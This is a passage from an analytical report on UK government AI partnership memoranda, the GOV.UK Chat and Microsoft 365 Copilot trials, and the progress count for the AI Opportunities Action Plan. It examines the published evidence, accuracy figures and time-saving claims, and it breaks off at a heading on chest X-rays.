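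The firmest commitments are about science and security. British researchers "will receive priority access" to four named Google DeepMind tools, including AlphaGenome, a model for understanding DNA, and AI co-scientist, which suggests theories and research proposals. The company also agreed to give AISI priority technical access to its most advanced models. Google DeepMind (2025) counted almost 190,000 UK researchers who had already used AlphaFold, its earlier system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

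The wording on public services is as noncommittal as in OpenAI's agreement. Google "will explore" offering departments Gemini for Government, a version of its Gemini model, and "may offer" engineers to help them. It "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. None of the undertakings has a deadline within the 36 months or a measure of success. Narayan named no deliverables for this agreement in March 2026 either.

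The UK government's press release about the agreement, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, led with the news that Google DeepMind would open its first automated research laboratory in the UK in 2026. Robots and AI would run experiments there, concentrating on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. In the memorandum, the parties had agreed only to support the launch of such facilities and had set no date.

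In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had fully implemented the memorandum, and who would oversee access to datasets for AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the work was "still in its early phases for many commitments", including datasets (Parallel Parliament, *DeepMind*, 2026). She did not say who would oversee access to them. Slow progress was understandable 11 weeks after the announcement, but ministers do not appear to have given a fuller account since.

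Narayan told Parliament in March that the laboratory would open that year. In an undated job advertisement, Google DeepMind said it was still "establishing" the facility, which it calls the Materials Discovery Laboratory. Neither the company nor the government seems to have announced its opening by early December, so the laboratory may miss the opening date in the press release.

### Nvidia and Cohere

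Nvidia's agreement is mainly about training people. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025), published on 9 June, the two sides said they wanted to build a workforce with AI skills. According to The PIE News' *New UK-US partnership set to accelerate Britain’s AI ambitions* (2025), the training company QA began offering Nvidia's courses in October to help the government meet its target of training 100,000 developers in AI by 2030.

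Nvidia reported in its blog post *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* that by mid-2026 its courses were part of QA's AI apprenticeships in England, and that people from more than 30 universities had taken two new courses on wireless technology. It said a parallel collaboration on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, had helped to start testbeds at four universities. It also said more than 200,000 British developers had joined its developer programme. The figure is twice the government's target, but it counts developers who joined the programme, who may not have completed a course.

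Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models to businesses and governments. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*, published on 16 June 2025, the UK government and Cohere committed to "exploring opportunities" to use Cohere's technology. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* listed the areas of work as government services, recruiting talent, AI security and research. Canada signed a similar agreement, but had also invested 240 million Canadian dollars in the company. No pilot or product appears to have followed from the UK agreement.

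### Why only Anthropic's agreement was followed by a pilot in DSIT

Time explains some of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2025, eight months after Anthropic signed, the tender had closed but DSIT had not announced a winner. A freedom of information request then might have received the same answer that Valliance got about OpenAI at a similar stage. But OpenAI's agreement is now more than 16 months old and still has no known pilot, so this explanation is becoming weaker.

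DSIT's actions after signing mattered more than the form of the agreement. For the Anthropic pilot, it had a specific service in mind, a team to run it and a competition with dates. It could have run that competition without a memorandum, since the tender was open to companies that had not signed one, though the memorandum may have helped officials learn what to ask for.

Nvidia's agreement produced results for a simpler reason, which is that the company would have wanted to do most of what it agreed to anyway. It already sold training, and every developer who learns to use its chips is a potential customer.

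### Whether partnerships avoid the scrutiny of procurement

The campaign group Privacy International objects that it is hard to see how governments' AI tools work and what happens to people's data. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, published in May 2026, the group reported that DSIT representatives call their partnerships with suppliers "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to scale a tool up, not just use it off the shelf. This distinction is weak, because a department can become just as dependent on a product it has helped develop.

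The memoranda do not exempt anyone from procurement rules. In his answer on competition on 24 March 2026, Narayan said those rules apply to AI partnerships as they do in other sectors. Anthropic's selection partly supports him, since DSIT advertised the work and any company with a suitable model could compete.

But the rules require much less disclosure for a contract with no monetary value. DSIT classed the tender as below the threshold for the full regime, so it had no duty to publish performance indicators. As a result, the public knows more about some ordinary purchases than about the free pilot, which could lead to a service for millions of people. The Ministry of Justice's ChatGPT licences have a published price, supplier and contract, and the £99,000 engineering job has an award notice. For the pilot, Anthropic's own announcement is one of the main sources.

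A free pilot also gives the winner an advantage that no clause about future procurement can remove. After a year with GDS, Anthropic would know the government's systems and users better than any other bidder for the national service. DSIT could have reduced this advantage by publishing the pilot's results and technical lessons for other companies to use.

Ministers have answered questions about procurement in general terms. In October 2026 an MP asked what discussions DWP had held with GDS and the government's cyber security bodies about buying AI. The minister replied that suppliers must provide evidence about their AI and its security, and that checks continue throughout a contract, but did not say whether any such discussions had taken place (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

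The government's main response is its AI Commercial Strategy. Narayan told Parliament in March that it gives officials a clear model for choosing how to obtain AI, encourages experiments and supports small British firms. MPs had earlier called a planned framework for buying AI "critical" to a healthy market and value for money, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. The strategy's success will depend on who wins contracts. Narayan described the strategy in an answer to an MP who had asked how many of DSIT's AI agreements were with companies based in Britain. He did not give a number, but wrote that all five memorandum partners had either a headquarters or a significant office in the country.

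### Dependence on American suppliers

Four of the five memoranda are with American companies or their subsidiaries. The party to the Google DeepMind agreement is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, although DeepMind began in Britain. The fifth memorandum, with the Canadian company Cohere, has produced the least.

Critics worry about lock-in, dependence on one supplier that makes it costly to switch to another. In November 2026 Computer Weekly reported a disclosure that ten of eleven Cabinet Office AI tools rely on American models. The figure matters because the Cabinet Office now leads on AI adoption across government. But it doesn't measure lock-in, since a department could use American models in every tool and still switch suppliers easily.

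Switching models may not be very hard. Redbox already let civil servants choose between three companies' models, and DWP gets Claude through an Amazon service that also sells models from other developers. A department would have to test the replacement and adjust its instructions, but would not have to start again. In this respect, signing agreements with several companies is safer than relying on one.

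The public sector probably depends more on cloud companies than on AI models. DWP, for example, would still depend on Amazon if it replaced Claude. The Next Web (2026) reported that 95% of public sector bodies spent money with the largest cloud companies in 2023–24. Of the £17.7 billion spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to those cloud companies or their resellers.

Having several American suppliers also doesn't protect the UK from restrictions imposed by the US government. In July 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed to US restrictions on access to Anthropic's newest models, and later to OpenAI's. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, the MPs concluded that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. A careers assistant can run well on an older model,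 so these restrictions may not have affected it. They are a bigger concern for work that needs the best models, such as cyber defence.

Asked about competition, Narayan argued that Britain needs international companies for their technology and expertise, and that the government is also supporting domestic ones. He cited a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for British companies and more public computing power. These measures may help British firms grow, but he did not explain how they would make departments less dependent on their current suppliers.

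On 31 August 2026, the government opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy technology from British AI firms. "Sovereign" in the scheme's title means the companies are British. According to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), the competitions are for tools to raise NHS productivity, make AI computing more efficient, connect AI to defence systems and test the security of AI agents. Firms can receive money upfront where appropriate and will keep the intellectual property they create.

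These terms are almost the opposite of those in the GOV.UK tender, which asked companies to work for a year without pay. They should allow small firms to compete, but the scheme is small, worth about 1% of the £9.9 billion that went to the big cloud companies and their resellers. None of the four competitions is for a general-purpose language model, so a British firm could win the NHS contract with a product that runs on Claude or GPT, and the NHS would still depend on an American model.

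## Two government trials with published results: GOV.UK Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot

DSIT ran no pilot under the OpenAI memorandum, but GDS has run large trials of two AI tools and published the results. One is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about government services. The other is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Microsoft's office programs, including Word, Outlook and Teams. GOV.UK Chat is the closer comparison, because its first public pilot used OpenAI's models and began eight months before the memorandum was signed.

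### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The aim is to base answers on official guidance rather than on the model's training data.

Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the tool from October 2025, GDS removes pages likely to contain personal data or unsuitable for a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000. It splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 short passages. An Amazon model then turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages about similar things have similar numbers.

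Chat first checks each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects any question that contains one. A language model then identifies the type of request, such as a greeting, a request for personal advice (which Chat does not give) or a question that guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, Chat can ask the user to clarify it. A filter blocks harmful or inappropriate requests.

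For a genuine question, the system converts the user's words into numbers in the same way and finds the passages closest in meaning, even if they use different words. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes an extra step that moves more current and relevant types of page up the ranking. The language model receives the best passages, with instructions to answer only from them and to cite the pages it uses. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model should give a partial answer. A language model then does a further check for advice, unsuitable language and poor quality before the user sees the answer and links to the source pages.

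This method makes invented answers less likely, but the search may still miss the page with the crucial exception, or the model may leave out a condition that was in the passage. The links are there so that users can catch such mistakes if they follow them.

### From OpenAI's models to Anthropic's

GDS changed suppliers during the tests:

| Stage | Users | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Private test, late 2023 | 1,000 people invited | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
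| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Release in the GOV.UK app, from March 2026 | Open to all app users | Anthropic's Claude |

The 2023 test is a good example of a pilot that found problems before a tool was released. GDS ran three internal phases and a trial with a dozen users before inviting 1,000 people. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful. But the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK, and in a few cases the model presented false information as fact. GDS kept working on the tool instead of releasing it.

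The web pilot was for people looking for business guidance. Markson (2024) reported in *DSIT ramps up GOV.UK AI Chatbot trial* that GDS would link to the chatbot from 30 business pages and give up to 15,000 people access. In *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the GDS team named OpenAI's models, estimated that collecting the data would take four weeks, and listed what it would study.

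By October 2025 GDS had moved to Claude, which it runs through Amazon's cloud service. When a reader asked why GDS had not used an open model, the lead product manager replied that the team had tested a range of models, including open-source ones, and chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers without being too slow. He gave no scores, so outsiders can't check how close the results were or how well OpenAI's newer models did.

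Anthropic also helped to develop the tool by giving advice and engineering support, according to DSIT's October record. DSIT described the procurement route as the "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" but did not explain the term. Anthropic's memorandum may have led to this arrangement, but DSIT did not mention the memorandum in the record.

The change of supplier is awkward for the OpenAI agreement because DSIT's best-known AI trial after the signing was of a chatbot whose model OpenAI had just stopped supplying. In July 2025 the government cited this GOV.UK chatbot, then intended for small businesses, as an example of its existing work with OpenAI. Eleven weeks later DSIT published its plan to test it with a competitor's model. However, OpenAI had no right to keep the work, and the government is less locked in than critics fear if it can change models after a large pilot.

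### What the public pilots measured

GDS published the combined results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* on 16 March 2026, five days before The Guardian's report on the OpenAI memorandum. Users of the web pilot asked 23,838 questions, and users of the app pilot asked 2,670 in four weeks.

The headline figures of more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions are therefore correct, but 94% of those users were in the web pilot. Only 641 members of the public had tried the app version before the release, and GDS recruited them through Apple's system for testing iPhone apps. GDS studied the app version closely for a trial of that size, reviewing the answers to 1,338 questions and watching 12 people use it.

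#### Accuracy

GDS's accuracy score for GOV.UK Chat rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools marked an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. GDS said many of the failed answers covered only part of the question.

Because this test is strict, the 10% of answers that failed it were not necessarily false, but an answer that omits a condition can mislead someone as badly as a false one. GDS did not say how many answers the 90% covered or how much of the marking it left to software. It credited the improvement to both its data scientists and better models, so the figures don't show how much of it came from switching to Claude. GDS also said Chat did better than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but gave no scores for them.

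#### Reliability and speed

In the web pilot, Chat sometimes gave no answer because of how people phrased their questions. GDS added the clarifying questions to deal with this, and Chat now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds. GDS tested different speeds on 144 people and found that they were more satisfied when answers came faster. GDS could show each answer as the model writes it, as many chatbots do, but would then have to redesign some of the safety checks.

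#### Safety

GDS counted 508 attempts to trick Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful response and reported that its safeguards had stopped all of them, although it could count only the attempts it noticed. The AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards before the app pilot. DSIT wrote that the institute found Chat resilient overall but pointed out that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

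#### Usefulness and trust

After the app pilot, 45 people, 7% of the users, answered a survey. Of these, 73% (about 33 people) found Chat useful and 64% (about 29) were satisfied with it. Even if the respondents were typical, the true figures for all users could be about 13 percentage points higher or lower.

The ratings were also almost the same as in 2023, when GDS had judged the answers too inaccurate for release. Users' opinions seem to be a poor guide to accuracy, probably because people who ask about tax or visas don't already know the answer. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users thought the answers had to be right because the information came from GOV.UK, and some were sure they would spot any mistakes. GDS rewrote the warnings and made users acknowledge them. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that Chat could be wrong.

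#### Time saved

GDS's first finding, based on what users told it, was that Chat offers "a faster way to get answers". DSIT was more cautious in its October record, where it wrote that in the web pilot Chat was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone, but "comparable to using GOV.UK Search".

That comparison matters because the search box already exists. Chat's main advantage may be that it can combine several pages into one answer, which DSIT said users liked as a starting point. GDS could have clarified this by publishing the results of its 99 usability tests, in which each participant had five timed tasks.

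### The release in the GOV.UK app

On 26 March 2026, GDS made Chat available to all users of the GOV.UK app without publicity, then launched it officially on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says the team used the quiet period to check the safety measures and see how people used the tool in real conditions. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions. GDS wrote that Chat was performing as well as in the pilot, but gave no new accuracy figure.

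If the pilot's rates held and all those questions were within Chat's scope, Chat gave about 13,000 answers, and about 1,300 of them did not meet GDS's standard. Most of those 1,300 were probably incomplete but harmless.

Few people used Chat compared with the government's ambitions for it. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch, so roughly 1% of them had tried Chat by then. DSIT hoped Chat would relieve call centres, some of which take about 100,000 calls a day, and said up to half of the calls were about things the chatbot could handle. Before the launch, Chat was answering about 300 questions a day.

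The pilots did not test that forecast. Some users told GDS that Chat had saved them a phone call, but GDS did not measure whether calls fell. GDS also found that some people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which Chat cannot offer. It plans to eventually let Chat transfer users to departments' support staff. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) still called the tool experimental.

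#### An outside test of tax questions

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, tested Chat in May 2026 with common questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praised some of the answers. Asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, Chat gave the correct £10,000 threshold and added that other circumstances might require a return.

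Chat also wrongly answered that no capital gains tax would be due when LITRG asked about someone giving a house to their sister. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

Chat also told someone with a pension of £33,000 that they did not need to repay their winter fuel payment. This is true only if their total income is below £35,000. The answer gave the threshold further down, but a person who stopped reading after the unqualified "No" could have been misled.

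LITRG found Chat less accurate than the 90% GDS reported, but LITRG tested only tax questions, used a much smaller sample and did not publish a score. GDS's figure could be right across all topics and still be too high for tax, one of the subjects people ask about most. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) noted that Chat does not draw on the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, which may limit it on harder questions. GDS could show whether Chat is less accurate on tax by publishing scores for each topic.

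### The cross-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot

In the Copilot trial, civil servants used the tool in their own work. GDS ran the trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024 in 12 public bodies, including DSIT, the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice. GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, published in June 2025, reported that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

The figure of 20,000 participants is the number of licences. About 80% of licence holders used Copilot in a given month, and the 26-minute figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered.

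The 26-minute figure is based on users' own estimates. GDS asked people how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, and they chose from ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour". GDS took the middle of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes and calculated the average. Over a working year, 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 days. The Ministry of Justice's later figure of 30 minutes for ChatGPT and Copilot combined may come from a similar exercise.

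The people who answered were probably keener on Copilot than the other licence holders. Only 2% of them had not used it, while about 20% of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. The average saving across all 20,000 licences is therefore probably below 26 minutes a day. It would be about 9 minutes if everyone who did not answer had saved nothing, but that is too pessimistic because many of them did use the tool.

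GDS acknowledged that the savings were self-reported and that it could not identify how people spent the time they saved. It also found that Copilot struggled with complex, nuanced or data-heavy work. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show whether staff with Copilot got more done than staff without it. It did show that people liked the tool, since 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

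### The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had 1,000 of the licences in the same trial (Thomas and Woolgar, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, 2025). It did its own evaluation with more demanding methods and published the results in August 2025 as *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*.

About 70% of DBT's licences went to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. DBT asked them all to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. It received 300 usable diaries, covering 1,424 tasks. Researchers also interviewed 13 users, consulted 6 colleagues who did not have Copilot, and watched 11 people do set tasks with or without it.

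At DBT, 72% of users were also satisfied. But DBT did not find robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement.

This is not evidence that Copilot had no effect, since DBT said that productivity was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. DBT also warned against comparing its findings with those of other departments, which used different methods. The GDS and DBT findings do not really contradict each other, because GDS reported how much time people thought they had saved, while DBT looked for signs that the savings had led to more work being done and found none.

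#### Savings that shrank on inspection

DBT asked whether people had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it. GDS's average takes neither into account. DBT counted the time as lost if people had thrown the output away or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

This cut the average saving per task from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis, from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming, and from 0.8 hours to zero for presentations. Weighted by how often people did each type of task, the overall average fell from about an hour to less than half an hour. The first figure was clearly too generous, but DBT's method may be too harsh, because a new task, such as summarising a meeting that nobody used to take notes on, can be worth doing.

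The observed tasks were a check on people's estimates. These are the average times and the accuracy scores out of 5:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
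| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users summarised reports much faster and better, which supports the diaries. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, where the diaries had shown a saving. They made slides faster but with many more errors, so someone would have had to spend time correcting them. Each row compares only two or three people with another three, so a single unusually good or bad participant could have changed the result.

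Microsoft's usage data is another reason to doubt that a typical licence holder saved 26 minutes a day. DBT's staff used Copilot an average of 1.14 times per working day, so each use would have to save 23 minutes. Using it to summarise a long report might save that much, but using it for an email saved 13 seconds in the observed tasks.

### How a reported saving can disappear

Suppose an official works 7 hours 24 minutes a day and reports that Copilot saves 26 minutes, about 6% of the day. Eight of those minutes are for an image the official would not have made without Copilot, which leaves 18. The official also overestimates by 8 minutes how long a briefing would have taken without Copilot, which leaves 10. The official spends half of those on a lunchtime walk, so 5 minutes are left for extra work, about 1% of the day.

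The numbers are invented, but DBT found evidence of each of these effects. Some interviewees said they had spent the time they saved on training or a walk.

A team that normally finishes 100 briefings a month would then finish about 101. Neither a manager nor an evaluator counting briefings in one small team could tell that apart from an ordinary good month. If ministers want only 100 briefings, the number finished won't change, and the saved time may go into better briefings or less overtime.

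Measures of output, such as a count of documents, can also understate the benefits. DBT found that neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff and more likely to recommend it. One user with hearing loss could relax more in meetings, knowing that Copilot would record anything they missed.

Both evaluations are early results about Copilot as it was in late 2024. Microsoft added features during the trial, and language models have improved a great deal since, so a repeat might give better results for data analysis and slides. DBT was still assessing value for money when it published the evaluation.

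### What made these trials informative

Around the start of the GOV.UK Chat app pilot, DSIT published a record of it on the ordinary form that public bodies use to describe an AI tool. The record lists GDS's Director of Products and Services as the senior owner. The pilot was limited to 2,000 users and would last four weeks, after which GDS would remove access. GDS had set six criteria for judging the answers, including factual accuracy, completeness and whether the answer kept to the guidance.

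The Copilot trial had a fixed period and a known group of users, and departments agreed to share their data with GDS in return for taking part. DBT also chose some users at random and asked people without Copilot what they had noticed. Because GDS and DBT both published their methods, readers can see that the 26-minute figure came from a survey and that the timed tasks involved only 11 people, and can use this evidence to dispute the government's conclusions.

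The trials also had weaknesses. The government did not state in the published reports what result would have led it to stop, which makes it easier to treat almost any result as a success. Government teams also evaluated their own projects. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords in March 2026 that "independent evaluation" was part of how the government assessed GOV.UK Chat, but GDS's published accuracy score came from its own assessment.

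A pilot with OpenAI would have needed much the same things: a service to improve, an official in charge, a group of users, an end date and a few things to measure. The 2024 web pilot had all of these except, perhaps, a publicly named official in charge, and GDS ran it on OpenAI's models without any memorandum.

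## The count of 38 out of 50 in the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Seven weeks before The Guardian reported that DSIT had run no trials under the OpenAI agreement, the same department announced that the government had met three-quarters of its national AI plan. DSIT published the figure on 29 January 2026, in a progress report with forewords by Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, and Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary. The government had met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 actions, or 76%, which left 12. Kendall also launched a dashboard with the progress of each action, which Number 10's data science team had built, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

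The count of 38 is harder to interpret than the absence of trials, because the actions vary greatly in size and DSIT did not explain what counted as meeting one.

### What the 50 actions ask for

Matt Clifford's three parts are very unequal. Thirty of the 50 actions are about foundations, 19 are about getting people to use AI, and only one is about home-grown AI companies. This is how they divide, with examples of what DSIT reported in January 2026:

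| Area | Actions | Number | Examples of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 1–6 | 6 | Five AI Growth Zones designated; a new supercomputer running in Bristol |
| Data | 7–13 | 7 | Over £100 million for a National Data Library; guidelines on making government data ready for AI |
| Skills and talent | 14–22 | 9 | Over 1 million free AI courses delivered; new scholarships launched |
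| Regulation and safety | 23–30 | 8 | £240 million for the AI Security Institute; a call for evidence on a scheme for testing AI products |
| Public sector use and purchasing | 31–46 | 16 | AI tools for councils, planners and the NHS at various stages |
| Business use | 47–49 | 3 | Eight AI "sector champions" appointed |
| Home-grown AI | 50 | 1 | A Sovereign AI Unit to invest in British companies, with up to £500 million |

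A simple count gives every action the same weight. Under action 2, the government has to expand public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. Under action 46, it had three months to identify some "quick wins". DSIT listed five of them in its response, published on the same day as the plan, so on a literal reading it met action 46 immediately. (It also promised to carry them out, which took longer.)

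Twelve of the actions, numbers 31 to 42, make up the "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method. Most are about preparing the government to run AI projects. The five pilot actions call for a framework for deciding whether to build or buy AI, a team that can make prototypes quickly, help with hiring specialists, a place to experiment with data and models, and a faster procurement process. In DSIT's published version of the plan, none of these five sets a number of pilots or names a company to run them with.

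In its response, the government often promised less than Clifford had recommended. Clifford wanted a centrally funded service to spread successful pilots, but DSIT promised to "scope the development of" one. He wanted national tenders for AI tools, but DSIT promised to scope options. He wanted shared AI software that could handle tens of millions of conversations with citizens, but DSIT promised to learn from countries such as Singapore and explore options. For five of the 12 "Scan, Pilot, Scale" actions, including the one on partnerships with AI companies, DSIT committed only to exploring or scoping.

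Action 38 lost the most in this way. Clifford had recommended providing small sums for pilots quickly, adding paperwork only as the sums grew, and paying start-ups for each round of a competition they got through. DSIT agreed to "scope and understand options" for a faster process but did not mention the payments. Its competition for the GOV.UK jobseekers' assistant later that year offered the winner no payment.

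The government agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations and partially agreed with two, one on licensing British media archives for training AI and the other on visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. On action 24, about copyright, it said only that it had launched a consultation. Ministers later told Parliament that the government had accepted all 50, which slightly overstates its response.

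### What counted as "met"

DSIT did not define "met" in the progress report or on its web page introducing the dashboard. Lawyers and industry representatives who used the dashboard described the status of various actions, but none mentioned a test that an action had to pass to be counted as met.

DSIT's wording allows two interpretations. Kendall wrote in the foreword that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions", which suggests that it had done what Clifford recommended. But according to the report's introduction, the government had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions", which may mean only that it had done what it promised in its response. DSIT used similar words on the report's web page.

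The difference matters for action 48, for example. Clifford wanted the government to appoint AI champions in important industries to work on AI adoption plans. In its response, the government promised only to identify where such people could be useful. It had eight champions by January 2026, so it had kept that promise. But the champions' plans came out only in June 2026 (Cabinet Office, *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans*, 2026), so Clifford's recommendation was still unfinished at the time of the count.

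Action 24 is evidence that DSIT sometimes used the stricter test. Clifford recommended reforming the UK's rules on text and data mining, the copying of works so that software can analyse them, to make the rules at least as competitive as the EU's. The government's only response was the consultation it had already launched. If the consultation had been enough, DSIT could have marked the action as met from the start. Instead, the dashboard showed the reform as not yet begun, according to the law firm CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). This one case does not settle the question, because DSIT may have treated action 24 differently from the recommendations it had agreed to.

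Some actions don't suit a yes-or-no answer. In an infographic published with the count, DSIT reported that AI computing capacity had grown from 2 exaflops (a measure of computing speed) in 2024 to 21 in 2025, against a target of 420 for 2030. That is a tenfold increase in a year but only 5% of the target, so marking the expansion as either met or unmet would be misleading.

It is also unclear who decided the status of each action. Peter Kyle had set up an AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT to track the plan and report to him regularly, so that unit probably judged them first. DSIT had given itself a role in 45 of the 50 responses, so it was largely assessing its own work. No outside body appears to have checked the results.

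The dashboard was still a big improvement on the OpenAI memorandum, which has no reporting arrangements. The government had published a status for each action, including those it had not met, so lawyers could point out within about a week where progress had stalled.

### The 12 actions not met

Regulation was the weakest area. The law firm Lewis Silkin found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, and graded the overall result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus". If Lewis Silkin was counting the eight actions in the plan's section on regulation and safety, about four of the 12 unmet actions were in that section, and the government had met 34 of the other 42, or 81%.

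Text and data mining reform is the only unmet action that the legal commentary clearly identifies. Lewis Silkin attributed the delay partly to changes in the EU's rules, which made them hard for the UK to match.

Action 27, on regulatory sandboxes, was probably another. A sandbox lets companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision when the normal rules would get in the way. Lewis Silkin reported that the government was still working on these, including a sandbox for the whole economy called the AI Growth Lab. DSIT wrote in its report that it had launched a call for evidence on the idea. Kendall's foreword to the same report could suggest that the Lab was already running, because it listed the Lab among initiatives "which create safe spaces to trial AI".

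MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, summarised the progress in this area as funding for AI assurance (checking that AI systems work as claimed), the Growth Lab consultation and more money for regulators to improve their knowledge of AI. Hersey (2026), also writing for MLex in *In UK’s plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard*, agreed that the regulatory aims had made the least progress.

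Whether DSIT marked action 23, on the AI Security Institute, as met would reveal a lot about its standards. In its response, DSIT had promised to consult on legislation for the most powerful AI models, and the government said it intended to give the institute a basis in law. DSIT's progress report described the institute's budget, staff and research but mentioned neither the consultation nor the legal change. If DSIT marked the action as met, it did so without reporting on the hardest part of its commitment.

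Lewis Silkin wrote that stronger AI legislation had not been among the previous year's commitments, which is not quite right given the promised consultation. It suspected, plausibly, that American caution about regulating AI had discouraged other governments from passing laws.

Outside regulation, techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK’s AI Opportunities Action* (2026) gives the best clues to the other 12 actions. It listed scaling pilots nationally, making AI part of everyday public services, and helping small businesses to develop and adopt AI as still in progress. The scaling service in action 39 and the support for small firms in action 49 were therefore probably among the 12, but techUK did not identify actions by number.

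An unmet action was not necessarily late. Eight of the 50 had deadlines after January 2026, including autumn 2027 for work with universities on AI degrees. The government had started some of these early, such as a master's scholarship in AI, which it had launched ahead of an autumn 2026 deadline.

### Five public service tools

The progress report describes several AI tools for public services. For five of them, this is the strongest evidence that DSIT gave in January 2026:

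| Item | Position in January 2026 | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutoring in schools | Tenders and partnership work due to start by March 2026 | Announcement |
| Planning decision tool | Tender published in November 2025; regional trials due by May 2026 | Announcement |
| Extract, which turns planning documents into data | Developed; due to be available to all councils by spring 2026 | Tool built, no use reported |
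| Minute, which writes up meetings | Supporting 1,000 officials in 22 councils | Tool in use |
| AI-assisted chest X-rays | 2.4 million scans, a third of the NHS total | Tool in wide use |

These items in the report are not necessarily separate actions in the plan. For example, the plan has no action on tutoring or planning applications, so finishing either tool would not by itself have raised the count to 39.

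None of the five came with a measured outcome, such as faster planning decisions or better school results. That is unsurprising for the first three, which had barely started, but more disappointing for Minute and the X-rays, which people were already using.

#### Tutoring

The report is inconsistent about whether the tutoring trials had started. Kendall wrote that "we have launched world-leading trials of AI tutoring in schools", and the introduction also refers to launching a pilot. Starmer wrote in his foreword that the government had "announced" trials. The main text is consistent with Starmer's wording, since it describes the tenders and the work with partners as still to come. DSIT also wrote that the tools "could" give up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils one-to-one tutoring, though nobody had yet chosen a product.

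#### Planning

The planning decision tool had a clearer goal, which was to halve the time needed for the most straightforward applications at first and eventually to make near-instant decisions possible. Regional trials would come before a national expansion in 2027. An evaluator could easily test whether the tool met that goal by comparing how long similar applications took with and without it, but would also need to check whether the decisions were as good.

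Extract already existed, so it was further along. DSIT predicted that it would save councils thousands of hours but did not report that any council had saved time yet.

#### Minute

A thousand officials in 22 councils used Minute, an average of about 45 per council. This was enough to learn from but a small part of local government. DSIT wrote that the tool reduced the time spent processing and summarising meetings, but gave no figure or method. Any figure would have needed careful checking, as the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot had shown.

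#### Chest X-rays

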